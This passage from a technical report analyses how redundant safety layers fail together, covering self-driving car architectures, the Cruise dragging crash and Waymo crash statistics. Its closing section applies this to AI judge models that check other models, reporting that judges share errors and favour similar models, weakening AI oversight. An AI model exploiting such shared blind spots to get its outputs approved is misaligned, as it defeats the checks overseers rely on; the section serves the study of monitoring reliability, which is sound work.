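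The company can also take cars out of the blacked-out area before the queue forms, since cars that are already stuck can't leave. Removing two-thirds of the cars would cut the requests in the example from 30 a minute to 10, which the agents could just about answer even at two minutes each. Waymo suspended its service almost six hours after the first signals failed. It told the March hearing that it had wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and PG&E's estimates of when the power would return had proved too optimistic. An alert based on the number of requests should shorten that delay, but it works only once the surge has begun. The utility's outage reports could give an earlier warning.

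San Francisco's agencies want regulators to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size, and joint exercises to test them. Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that its rulemaking should address. The commission's proposed *Track 1A Decision* (September 2026) covers permits, exemptions and airports, but has no section on emergency planning. Since July 2026, a separate state law has required companies to connect emergency services that call their hotline to a human operator within 30 seconds. A company can meet that standard during a city-wide failure only if it has enough staff for the surge in calls.

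Waymo acted earlier in the storms of November 2026. It tracked the rain in advance and reduced its fleet before pausing its Bay Area service at about 11 am on 18 November, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). One car still blocked a flooded junction and another broke down, but this was a much smaller problem than hundreds of stranded cars. St. Clair's *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (2026) reported that Waymo agreed to pause before the heavy rain arrived in the next storm. Pausing early works for a forecast storm but not for an earthquake, when the cars would already be on the road. It also takes away rides when people may need them most, which will matter more if cities come to depend on robotaxis for evacuations.

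## Designing for independence and proving it

No practical amount of test driving can show that two channels are almost perfectly independent, so manufacturers have to use the design to argue that they are. They search for shared causes of failure, remove those they can, and then try to show that the remaining ones are rare enough.

### Dependent failure analysis

ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard, requires a dependent failure analysis wherever a safety argument relies on two parts not failing together. *Sicherheitsanalysen von Fail-Operational-Systemen für einen Nachweis nach ISO 26262* (Schmid, 2021), a doctoral thesis written at BMW, sets out the steps of this analysis for cars with a main and a backup channel. The same steps also work for a car with a camera channel and a lidar-radar channel, either of which can trigger the brakes.

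Engineers first identify which parts must be independent. They take an accident, such as hitting a stopped vehicle, and draw a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that could lead to it. The car hits the stopped vehicle only if both channels miss it, so the channels must be independent. For running a red light, there is no second channel to analyse. Neither lidar nor radar can read the colour of a signal, so a failure of the camera channel is enough to cause the accident.

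Next, they list the causes that the two channels could share. The standard requires them to consider random hardware faults, ageing, the environment, shared external resources, and mistakes in development, manufacturing, installation and maintenance. Most companies use checklists, because a full analysis of every fault in a large system takes too long. For the two sensing channels, part of the list might look like this:

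| Shared cause | How it could disable both channels | Separation or diversity | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | One supply drops | Separate batteries, cables and ground points | A collision that damages both |
| Vehicle speed | Both calculate the braking distance from the same wrong speed | Wheel sensors for one channel, radar for the other | A wrong formula for the distance |
| Calibration | A workshop aligns both with a faulty tool | Different tools, and a comparison of the two outputs | An error that shifts both equally |
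| Weather | Fog degrades the cameras and the lidar | Radar, and a ban on driving in thick fog | Fog that the car detects too late |
| Software tools | One conversion tool distorts both networks | Different tools, or tests before and after conversion | Gaps in those tests |
| Training data | Both datasets lack the same objects | Separate collection and labelling | Objects that neither dataset contains |

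The speed signal example comes from a real case, in which Schmid tested the method on software that calculates steering, drive and braking forces. The software had a main and a backup version. Both used the same speed signal, and a fault in it could have switched both off. The remedy was to give the backup its own speed estimate. This works only if that estimate is available and accurate enough, so the engineers recorded the assumption to recheck it after every design change. The two safety managers who tried the method considered these rechecks essential because, in their experience, design changes can introduce shared failures that nobody notices.

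Finally, the engineers have to argue that the remaining risk is small. In Schmid's example of two channels that each fail about once in a million hours, a beta factor of just 1% makes a joint failure 10,000 times as likely as if the channels were independent. But carmakers don't normally calculate this, because they have no reliable data on shared failures, and ISO 26262 refers them to expert judgement. Schmid thinks carmakers could collect such data, as the nuclear industry has, if cars stored the exact time, cause and effect of every fault.

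### Faults in learned behaviour

A system diagram can show a shared speed signal but not a blind spot shared by two neural networks. Schmid notes that sensor limitations do not count as faults under ISO 26262.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW dealt with this gap in its first Level 3 system, which drives by itself but can ask the driver to take over. Under ISO 26262, engineers are supposed to resolve every error they find. This doesn't work for perception, because extensive testing will always turn up some object that the system detected too late or not at all. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such limitations, but Werling and colleagues complain that it is vague about how to turn a safety target for the whole car into targets for its components.

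They also note that radar and lidar rely on different physics, but the software for both sometimes has difficulty separating a stationary object from the background. Two such channels could pass a checklist for separate power supplies, computers and development teams and still miss the same parked car. The training-data row of the table doesn't solve this problem, because engineers can confirm that two datasets are separate but cannot list the objects missing from both.

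Dependent failure analysis is good at finding shared parts and signals. For learned behaviour, it can suggest where to look, but someone still has to measure how often the channels fail on the same scenes.

### What each architecture still shares

Different architectures remove different shared causes of failure. In a doer/checker design, one channel drives and a simpler one blocks unsafe commands. The car still needs to be controlled after a command is blocked, so a doer/checker/fallback design adds a channel that can bring it to a stop.

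| Design | Main protection | What the channels can still share |
|---|---|---|
| Three identical channels with a vote | Outvotes a random fault in one channel | Software, training data, map and requirements |
| Three different channels with a vote | Also outvotes a mistake made by one team | Requirements, hard scenes and often the map |
| Doer/checker | Blocks commands that the checker recognises as unsafe | The list of detected objects, if the checker gets it from the doer |
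| Doer/checker/fallback | Also keeps the car under control after a veto | Sensors, the map, and sometimes one checker for both driving channels |

*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs for a highway pilot that drives on motorways without human supervision. One design takes a vote among three channels with different software. The other three are variants of doer/checker/fallback. In the channel-wise variant, one checker judges both the doer and the fallback. In the layer-wise variant, each has its own checker. In AD-EYE, only the doer has a checker.

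The researchers assumed that each complex component, including the checkers, fails once in 100,000 hours, and each simple voter or selector once in a million. In the main scenario, 12.5% of the complex components' failures came from common causes that could disable two or more of them. A failed component gave wrong outputs 30% of the time and otherwise went silent. When no channel could drive, the car carried out a stopping manoeuvre stored in advance, which succeeded 85% of the time.

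Over 35,000 hours, the layer-wise design was the least likely to reach an unsafe state, followed by the channel-wise design. The voting design kept the car running longest if its channels rarely disagreed, but it was less safe over time because the car kept driving after losing a channel. The channel-wise design stopped at the first failure, which reduced service but limited the time spent driving with a fault. AD-EYE was in between. Its average time to failure rose when failed components gave wrong outputs more often, partly because nobody noticed that the fallback had failed.

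The researchers also varied the share of common-cause failures from 5% to 20%. A larger share made every design last longer on average, but barely changed their ranking or how often each eventually ended in an unsafe state. The designs lasted longer because the model counts one shared event in place of several separate ones, which makes failure events less frequent. By its formulas, three complex components have about 2.9 failure events per 100,000 hours when the share is 5%, and 2.6 when it is 20%. Julitz and colleagues found the same effect in systems that need all their components.

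These results don't show that common causes hardly matter. The model gives every design the same share of them, so it can't show how much a very different checker would help. In the model, failures are also permanent and occur at a constant rate, like broken hardware, whereas a perception error may last two seconds in one difficult scene. 35,000 hours is about four years of non-stop driving without a repair. For a car that mechanics inspect regularly, the early part of the comparison is more relevant, and the voting design with few disagreements does better there. Drago and colleagues present the results as trade-offs between designs, not as predictions for real cars.

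### A checker that may have no faults

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*, found a case in which engineers can multiply probabilities without assuming that two channels fail independently. One channel must be a checker so simple that it may contain no faults.

Let p be the probability that the doer fails on a random trip, and q the probability that the checker contains any fault. A fault-free checker blocks every dangerous command. For a faulty one, assume the worst, which is that it fails on every trip where the doer fails. The system can then fail only if the doer fails and the checker is faulty, so

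P(both fail) ≤ p × q

The two probabilities can be multiplied because q is the chance that the checker contains a fault. Any such fault was there before the car set off, so a hard scene doesn't change q. If the doer fails on one trip in 10,000 and q is 1%, the system fails on at most one trip in a million.

Two complex channels don't get this benefit because both almost certainly contain faults, so q is close to 1 and the formula guarantees no improvement over the doer alone. A second complex channel may still help a lot, but how much depends on how often its faults affect the same inputs as the first channel's, and Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that they often do.

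One weakness of the argument is that nobody knows p and q exactly, and the uncertainties about them can be linked. If the requirements leave out a hazard, for example, the doer and the checker may both mishandle it. Littlewood and Rushby suggest setting aside some probability for the case in which both channels are bad. If this is one in 100,000 in the example, the total rises from 1 to 11 failures per million trips, and 10 of those 11 come from this case.

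A car's checker can be simple if it doesn't have to perceive anything. Checking that a planned path keeps clear of every object on a list takes little code, and engineers could try to prove that code correct. But the list comes from neural networks, which certainly make mistakes, so q, the probability that the whole checker is imperfect, is 1.

Suppose a doer makes a dangerous planning error on one trip in 10,000 and a dangerous perception error on another one in 10,000. A checker that works from the doer's own list of objects and has a 1% chance of containing a fault cuts the planning errors to one in a million trips. It catches none of the perception errors, so the total risk falls by only about half. A second neural network in the checker could catch some perception errors, but the benefit would again depend on how much the two networks' mistakes differ.

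Another option is a checker that brakes for any solid cluster of lidar points in the car's path. It needs no training and could plausibly be free of programming faults. It might have caught the failures in *Fail2Drive* where the lidar data clearly showed an obstacle that the network ignored. It would not catch an object that returns too few points, such as a person in dark clothing in fog, and it might brake for tyre spray. Littlewood and Rushby's multiplication would then be valid for the narrower hazard of objects that the lidar detects clearly but the doer misses.

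### Mobileye's case for two sensing channels

Mobileye uses the same split as the worked example in a design it calls True Redundancy. One subsystem uses only cameras and the other only radar and lidar, and each has to build a complete picture of the surroundings. The design is attractive mainly because testing two independent channels takes far less driving than testing the whole system directly. Mobileye can also sell the camera subsystem for driver assistance and learn from the cars that use it.

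This depends on the channels being approximately independent. The company's 2017 paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, requires joint misses to be at most c times as frequent as they would be if the channels were independent. If two channels each fail once in 10,000 hours, a target of 10 million hours between joint failures allows c to be as high as 10, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.0009.

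Published tests don't show whether real cars meet this condition. Cao and colleagues' measurements of camera and lidar detectors give a c of only about 1.5, but these detectors miss so often that c could not have exceeded 1.9. The maximum c is one divided by the higher of the two miss rates, so it would be 100,000 for channels that each miss one danger in 100,000. A low c measured on detectors that fail often therefore gives little information about channels that almost never fail.

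*A Safety Architecture for Self-Driving Systems* (Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the argument, replaces the vote with three roles. A primary system proposes an answer, a guardian checks whether it is acceptable, and a fallback takes over if it isn't. This suits questions such as where the lane runs, because three good systems may each give a slightly different answer, leaving no majority. The whole system fails only if at least two of the three parts are wrong, so the parts need the same approximate independence as the voting systems did.

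The two-channel version also involves a trade-off between missed objects and false stops. If either channel can trigger the brakes, two channels that each brake unnecessarily once in 10,000 hours will together do so about once in 5,000 hours. The squared figure can therefore apply to only one of the two error types.

Nor does the argument extend beyond sensing, since the two channels may still share a map and planning software.

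### How BMW's framework handles dependence

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. A comfort channel combines data from all the sensors and does the normal driving. The camera, lidar and radar each also have their own channel, which checks whether the car is keeping a safe distance. If two of these three channels detect a violation, the car switches to a safe fallback path.

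Werling and colleagues explain the method with a scenario in which a stopped car partly blocks the lane, using illustrative numbers rather than the real product's. The scenario occurs once in 50 hours of driving, and the system is allowed to fail in at most one of every 2 million encounters. Encountering the scenario 2 million times in ordinary traffic would take 100 million hours.

Engineers therefore stage 1,000 encounters on a test track, in which the three channels miss the stopped car 0, 1 and 2 times. To be cautious, they add one miss to each count and two encounters to the total, which gives miss rates of about 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000. If the channels are independent, the vote misses the car in about 11 of a million encounters. Supporting the same figure by testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters without a miss.

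That hundredfold saving requires the channels to fail independently. With a correlation of just 0.01 between each pair of channels, the vote would fail three to six times as often, depending on how often all three failed together. The 1,000 staged encounters would provide almost no evidence about this correlation, because there is a more than 90% chance that they would include no joint miss.

The framework reduces this problem by looking for the causes of dependence. Engineers estimate each channel's performance separately for each scenario, since some scenarios, such as a stationary obstacle, can be hard for several sensors. They train the channels on separate datasets and check the training tools for errors. They also run experiments to find out which conditions affect detection, and these experiments need to vary the conditions together. In a demonstration with simulated data, 100 runs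 that changed one condition at a time did not reveal the effect of a stopped car's angle, because the angle mattered only at higher speeds. A set of 96 runs covering every combination of conditions revealed it.

Engineers keep a condition with a weak effect in the analysis if it affects several channels. They then model how the conditions, sensors and brakes depend on one another. Rain, for example, shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles and makes the road slippery, so late detections tend to occur when the car needs more room to stop.

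In the blocked-lane example, 100,000 simulated encounters gave about 1.1 severe or fatal injuries per million hours, more than seven times the rate assumed for human drivers. The main cause was the car's speed, which shortened the detection distance in all three channels and lengthened the braking distance. The remedy was to limit how much faster the car could drive than the traffic in the next lane. This directly reduced a cause that affected all three channels, and may well have helped more than adding a fourth sensor would have.

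The framework is weaker on complete misses, which Werling and colleagues say generally have the most severe consequences. It models in detail how shared conditions delay detection, but the example treats complete misses as independent within a given scenario. Engineers could use a beta factor instead, but Werling and colleagues concede that failures this rare provide too little data to estimate one. BMW's narrow operating limits help, because a slow car in a traffic jam encounters fewer kinds of hazard than a robotaxi in a city. Monitoring after release is another check. In one example, a team reviews every emergency stop across the fleet and shuts the system off on stretches of road where the stops cluster.

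### What diversity costs

Channels that differ will sometimes disagree even when none is faulty. In the highest of Drago and colleagues' three settings, this happened once in 10,000 hours, and it made the voting design the least safe of all. A rough calculation shows why. If every such disagreement triggers the stored stopping manoeuvre, and 15% of those manoeuvres fail, the car ends up in an unsafe state about once in 67,000 hours, which is more often than any one of its complex components fails. A more tolerant voter would cause fewer of these stops but would also be more likely to treat two different wrong answers as a match.

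False alarms create a similar conflict. Developers often make a channel wait until it has detected an object several times in a row, which filters out brief errors but delays braking. The delay matters even at the modest speeds of BMW's system. If a car braking from 60 km/h at 7 metres per second squared would stop just short of an obstacle, the same car braking 0.2 seconds later would hit it at about 25 km/h. In the blocked-lane example, BMW's engineers rejected a shorter wait because it would have caused too much false braking. Every extra detection rule involves the same trade-off, because it helps in a rare scenario but can trigger a false stop at any moment of the drive.

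Diverse channels also need more development and testing. ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest, and normally allows two independent components built to grade B to meet a grade D requirement together. But each component must be able to satisfy the original requirement by itself, and no perception channel can be guaranteed to detect every pedestrian. Werling and colleagues therefore conclude that each of the three channels has to meet the full grade. All three sensors can record the same test-track runs, and engineers can replay the recordings through each new software release. The training data, however, has to come from separate collections, or the channels lose some of their independence.

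## What crashes and crash rates show about layers of protection

Safety engineers often explain accidents with the Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason developed in the 1990s. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are the holes. A hazard causes an accident only if it passes through a hole in every slice. For a robotaxi, the slices might be the driving software, a collision-avoidance system, the manoeuvre that brings the car to a stop and a remote agent.

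In Reason's Swiss cheese model, one management decision can open holes in several layers of protection at once, as Uber's decisions did before the Tempe crash. Layers with a common origin also tend to have holes in the same places. Each extra layer would multiply the protection if holes lined up only by chance, as the picture of cheese slices can suggest, but shared causes reduce that benefit.

### The Cruise crash

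On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, then dragged her along the road while trying to pull over. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash in a partly redacted report that Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator.

The robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, a woman walked into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her in front of the robotaxi. This timeline combines findings from Exponent and *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024).

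| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −38.3 | The ADS starts tracking the pedestrian |
| −4.8 | Its predicted paths for her and the Nissan are consistent with a collision, but it does not consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.3 | The ADS classifies her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | The ADS brakes and steers because something occupies the space ahead |
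| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote agents connect |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, and that the robotaxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the first collision. The second conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact, since the Nissan had hit her two seconds before that.

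The pull-over matters more for redundancy. After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car where it was or pulled it out of traffic, depending partly on which side had been hit. It determined the side from where the ADS had been tracking objects just before the impact. The woman was lying on the ground, mostly hidden from the lidars used for this tracking, which could detect only a raised leg pointing towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact and chose to pull over.

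As a precaution for uncertain objects, Cruise's collision software treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so losing the pedestrian's classification didn't change its response. The precaution didn't help because the system had her position wrong.

A second error then kept the robotaxi from staying where it was. It was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end, but the map had the wrong label for the lane's edge, so the ADS kept looking for a better place to stop. The robotaxi dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Her legs were in a side camera's view throughout, but the ADS detected them only briefly and never tracked them.

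The fallback therefore started from the same mistaken model of the scene as the driving function. Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so a backup computer designed to take over only when the main one failed would not have been activated. The map error looks like a separate weakness that happened to coincide with this one.

The layer that finally stopped the car used different information. The woman's body was resisting the car's motion, and the left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. The ADS treated this as a problem with the car's ability to move and stopped, still without recognising that anyone was underneath. If it hadn't stopped then, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

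Remote agents could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over when they connected. Koopman recommends that cars wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision. He suspects that criticism of stranded robotaxis had led Cruise to favor moving its cars quickly. Waiting would block a lane for longer but should add little to the agents' workload, because collisions are rare.

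Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 copies of the ADS, all with the same defect. Cruise estimated from past driving data and simulations that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its software update would have kept the car where it first stopped.

### The cases side by side

The table covers the main failures in operation described so far.

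| Case | Layers present | Layers that failed | Shared cause or link | What held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5, 1996 | Two inertial units | Both | Same software and shutdown rule | Nothing |
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | ADS, safety driver | Both | Company decisions that left the driver as the main protection | Nothing |
| Cruise, 2023 | Driving function, post-crash response, remote agents | The first two; agents connected too late | Wrong position for the pedestrian | Wheel-rotation check, late |
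| Waymo, towed pickup, 2023 | Driving software, collision avoidance | Both, in two cars | Same wrong prediction in both cars; role of collision avoidance unpublished | Nothing known |
| Waymo, utility pole, 2024 | Map edge, damage score | Both | Possibly reliance on the map, which hid the wrong score | Nothing |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes, 2026 | Driving software, corrective update | Both | Same software in every car; update too narrow | Suspension of freeway rides |
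| Waymo, Austin school bus, 2026 | ADS, remote agent | Agent, then ADS | The ADS relied on the agent's answer | Nothing, though nobody was hurt |
| San Francisco blackout, 2025 | Cars' own rules, remote agents | Agents overloaded | Power cut | Cars' own handling of most dark signals |
| Apollo Go, Wuhan, 2026 | Unpublished | At least 100 cars stopped | Unpublished | Stopping, with no reported injuries |

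In several of these cases, one layer took its information from another layer or shared a source with it. The Cruise fallback used the driving function's object positions, and in Austin the car used the agent's answer. Adding a layer that depended on the same information would have added little protection in either case.

However, the table can't show how often layers fail together. Crashes and recalls enter the record because nothing stopped the failure in time, but when one layer compensates for another's failure, there is usually no public report. If a car crashes only when two layers both fail, an investigator will find a double failure behind every crash, whether the correlation between the layers' failures is zero or 0.6. To distinguish these cases, the investigator would need to know how many times only one layer failed.

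### Crash rates against human drivers

Crash rates avoid part of this problem because they also account for miles without a crash. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It takes its crash data from the reports companies must file with NHTSA, and publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis.

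The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, but does not adjust the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), using the federal reports for driverless cars and state police databases for human drivers. The study covered 50 million Waymo miles and 222 billion human miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024, according to Lewinsky's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*. The last row below gives the study's main result,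 as reported by Smart Cities Dive.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Reportable to the police (IIHS) | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. Even for serious injuries, the rarest outcome, Waymo's percentages imply about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. An independent study also found a large reduction, so Waymo's choice of method is unlikely to explain the result.

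The size of the advantage is less certain. Crash data for driverless cars include contacts that a human driver might never report to the police, so IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts only crashes that a person would typically report, which takes some judgement. Streetsblog USA (2026) reports a 76% reduction in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and suggests that inconsistencies in what counts as reportable may explain the gap. Austin was an exception to the overall result, although Waymo's own later figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there.

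Streetsblog also considers the human standard far too low. The benchmark includes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers. Waymo says it can't calculate a comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day.

Waymo's crash comparison is a limited measure of layers of protection, mainly because it counts only events in which something touched a Waymo car. A robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus, enters an empty closed lane or delays an ambulance adds miles to the record but no crashes. The comparison therefore leaves out the freeway closures and most of the harm from the San Francisco blackout.

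Some of the crashes that do count provide little evidence about Waymo's safeguards. Nearly half of its injury crashes, 88 of about 183, were front-to-rear collisions. The IIHS study found that Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. In many of the 88, another driver probably hit the Waymo car, and a second computer or a better lidar could have done little to prevent it.

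### Why a low rate doesn't show that the layers are independent

A low crash rate is good evidence that the whole system works under the conditions in which it has driven. It doesn't show how much each layer contributes, because very different combinations of strong and weak layers can produce the same crash rate.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Driving function fails | 1 trip in 1,000 | 1 trip in 100,000 |
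| Backup misses | 1 in 1,000 of those failures | 1 in 10 of those failures |
| Both fail | 1 trip in a million | 1 trip in a million |
| Both fail if a bad release makes the driving function fail on 1 trip in 100 | 10 trips in a million | 1,000 trips in a million |

The two systems have identical crash records before the bad release. System B is safe almost entirely because its driving function is very good, and its backup misses many of the hazards that the driving function misses. Its owner would learn this only when the driving function performed worse, perhaps after a software update or a launch in a snowy city. Waymo acknowledges that its record so far includes no appreciable snowfall.

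A shared weakness can matter even if it is too rare to show up in an average. Waymo's figures imply about one serious-injury crash per 90 million miles. If a fleet that safe had a defect like Cruise's that caused a serious injury once every 10 million miles, its serious-injury rate would rise tenfold. At once every 100 million miles, the other end of Cruise's estimate, the rate would roughly double. After 50 million miles without such a crash, the company still could not rule out a defect that causes one every 100 million miles.

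### A model of perception and planning failures

Another approach is to model the layers separately and calculate how often they fail together. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) simulate a car that moves between eight states. The states differ in whether the car is at an intersection or between intersections, whether it is driving above or below 15 metres per second, and whether it faces a hazard that requires braking. The researchers used recordings of human drivers to estimate how often the car changes state.

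When a hazard appears, the perception system detects it in time or late. In either case, the driving policy, which here includes planning and any safety monitor, may fail to respond correctly. The model allows the policy to fail more often after a late detection, so it doesn't assume that the two layers are independent.

With perfect perception and a policy that causes accidents at a rate of 1 per 100,000 hours spent facing hazards, the car had just over a 3% chance of an accident in 9,100 hours of driving. With a policy ten times as reliable, the chance was well below 1%. At high speed, perception failures did more harm between intersections than at them, while the reverse was true at low speed.

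The last set of simulations combined both kinds of failure. The policy's failure rate after timely detection almost completely determined the result. Its failure rate after late detection hardly mattered, even when it was 1,000 times as high as after timely detection. Popov and colleagues take this as an example of the value of defence in depth, because an accident after late detection requires both layers to fail on the same hazard.

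That conclusion depends on the assumed rates. The highest accident rate they tried after a late detection was one per 1,000 hours spent facing hazards. If a hazard lasts four seconds, the car crashes after fewer than one in 900,000 late detections, which seems very optimistic for a car that was late to detect something it needed to brake for.

Suppose instead that the car overlooks one hazard in 10,000, as in several of the simulations, and crashes in 1% of those cases. Overlooked hazards would then cause one crash per million hazards encountered. A policy that fails once in 100,000 hours would cause about one crash per 90 million correctly detected hazards lasting four seconds each. Joint failures would therefore cause about 90 times as many crashes as policy failures alone, which reverses the conclusion.

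The researchers acknowledge that some of these rates may be impossible to measure accurately. They present the model mainly as a tool for early design, when engineers have to decide how reliable each part needs to be. The model is useful for finding which numbers matter. The conditional failure rate is one of them, but the simulations varied it over too narrow a range to show this.

### The data that operators would need to publish

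To measure dependence between two layers, outsiders need to know how often both layers handled a hazard, how often only one did, and how often neither did, the same kind of counts needed for two object detectors. Crash reports cover some of the cases where neither layer handled the hazard and almost none of the others. CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026) reports that the IIHS considers the federal monitoring system inadequate even for tracking a large expansion of driverless cars.

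An operator could start by publishing how often its backup collision-avoidance system acted because the driving software had not. It would also have to record what the backup would have done when the driving software handled a hazard correctly, because the backup's misses in those cases would otherwise go unnoticed. If the backup missed 1% of all hazards but 10% of those that the driving software missed, the two systems would share weaknesses.

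Failures in which both layers miss a hazard but no crash follows are the hardest to count, because the trip may look uneventful in the car's logs. Operators could find some of these cases by having people review a random sample of recordings, including trips on which no system raised an alarm. Staging hazards on a test track would also help, because the testers know what the car should have detected.

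Each count needs the software version, weather, lighting and type of road, along with the miles driven in each condition. Combining several years of software releases, for example, could hide a defect that existed for only three months. Operators would also need to publish the number of remote assistance requests, which they have so far refused to disclose, along with response times and the share of wrong answers.

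## Correlated errors among AI models that check one another

Robotaxi operators don't publish how often two layers miss the same hazard. Outsiders can count joint failures among language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, because some public leaderboards release many models' answers to the same questions. These counts matter because companies now use models to check other models. A judge model may grade another model's answers, select its training examples or approve an agent's actions before they take effect.

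When one AI model judges another's answers, the two form a doer/checker design in which both parts are usually neural networks. They may have learned from much the same web text, and a single developer may have trained both with the same methods. If they share a misconception, the checker accepts the doer's wrong answer, and nobody can tell that approval from approval of a correct answer.

### How often two models make the same mistake

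*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the Helm leaderboard, and 349 models on 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. When both models in a pair got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

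Random picking is a weak baseline, because models that have nothing else in common can still choose the same tempting wrong option. The percentages also don't measure how often both models are wrong. But the danger with a judge is that it gives the same wrong answer as the doer, since a judge that made a different mistake would probably still reject the doer's answer.

With other factors held constant, sharing a developer raised agreement on the Hugging Face questions by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more often when wrong, even if they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

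Current models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, close to the values for image networks given the same picture. By the earlier formula, when one of these judges is wrong, another has about a 60% chance of being wrong too. When a leading model was paired with a small, freely downloadable one, the correlation was only 0.07. The experiment doesn't identify the cause, but the correlation between leading models barely changed after adjusting for how difficult each case was for the small models.

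### Judges that favour models like themselves

Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity, because two accurate models agree mostly by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore subtract the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. They call the result CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

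Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would choose the same wrong option on about 1%, so the expected agreement is 65%. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is about 0.42. The full measure uses the probability each model assigns to every option instead of only its final choice.

The researchers then had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to it, including models from other developers. The link remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. A developer who relied on one judge from the Qwen family would have picked the weaker of two models. That judge accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% from a larger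 Llama model, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

Across 130 models, CAPA, a measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap, rose with accuracy for models from different developers. Goel and colleagues worry that as mistakes become harder to find, people will rely more on AI judges that are increasingly likely to share them. Their evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions. Testing for a cause would require making a model less similar to the others without making it worse.

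### What a panel of judges is worth

Using several judges is the obvious remedy. Statisticians estimate how much independent information a panel contains with a formula for effective votes, where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Adding judges can't raise the effective number of independent votes above 1/ρ, where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their votes with the majority view of 100 people. Even when all nine models agreed, they matched the human majority only 90.9% of the time. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 combinations of models and instructions that checks labels for online shopping.

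| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
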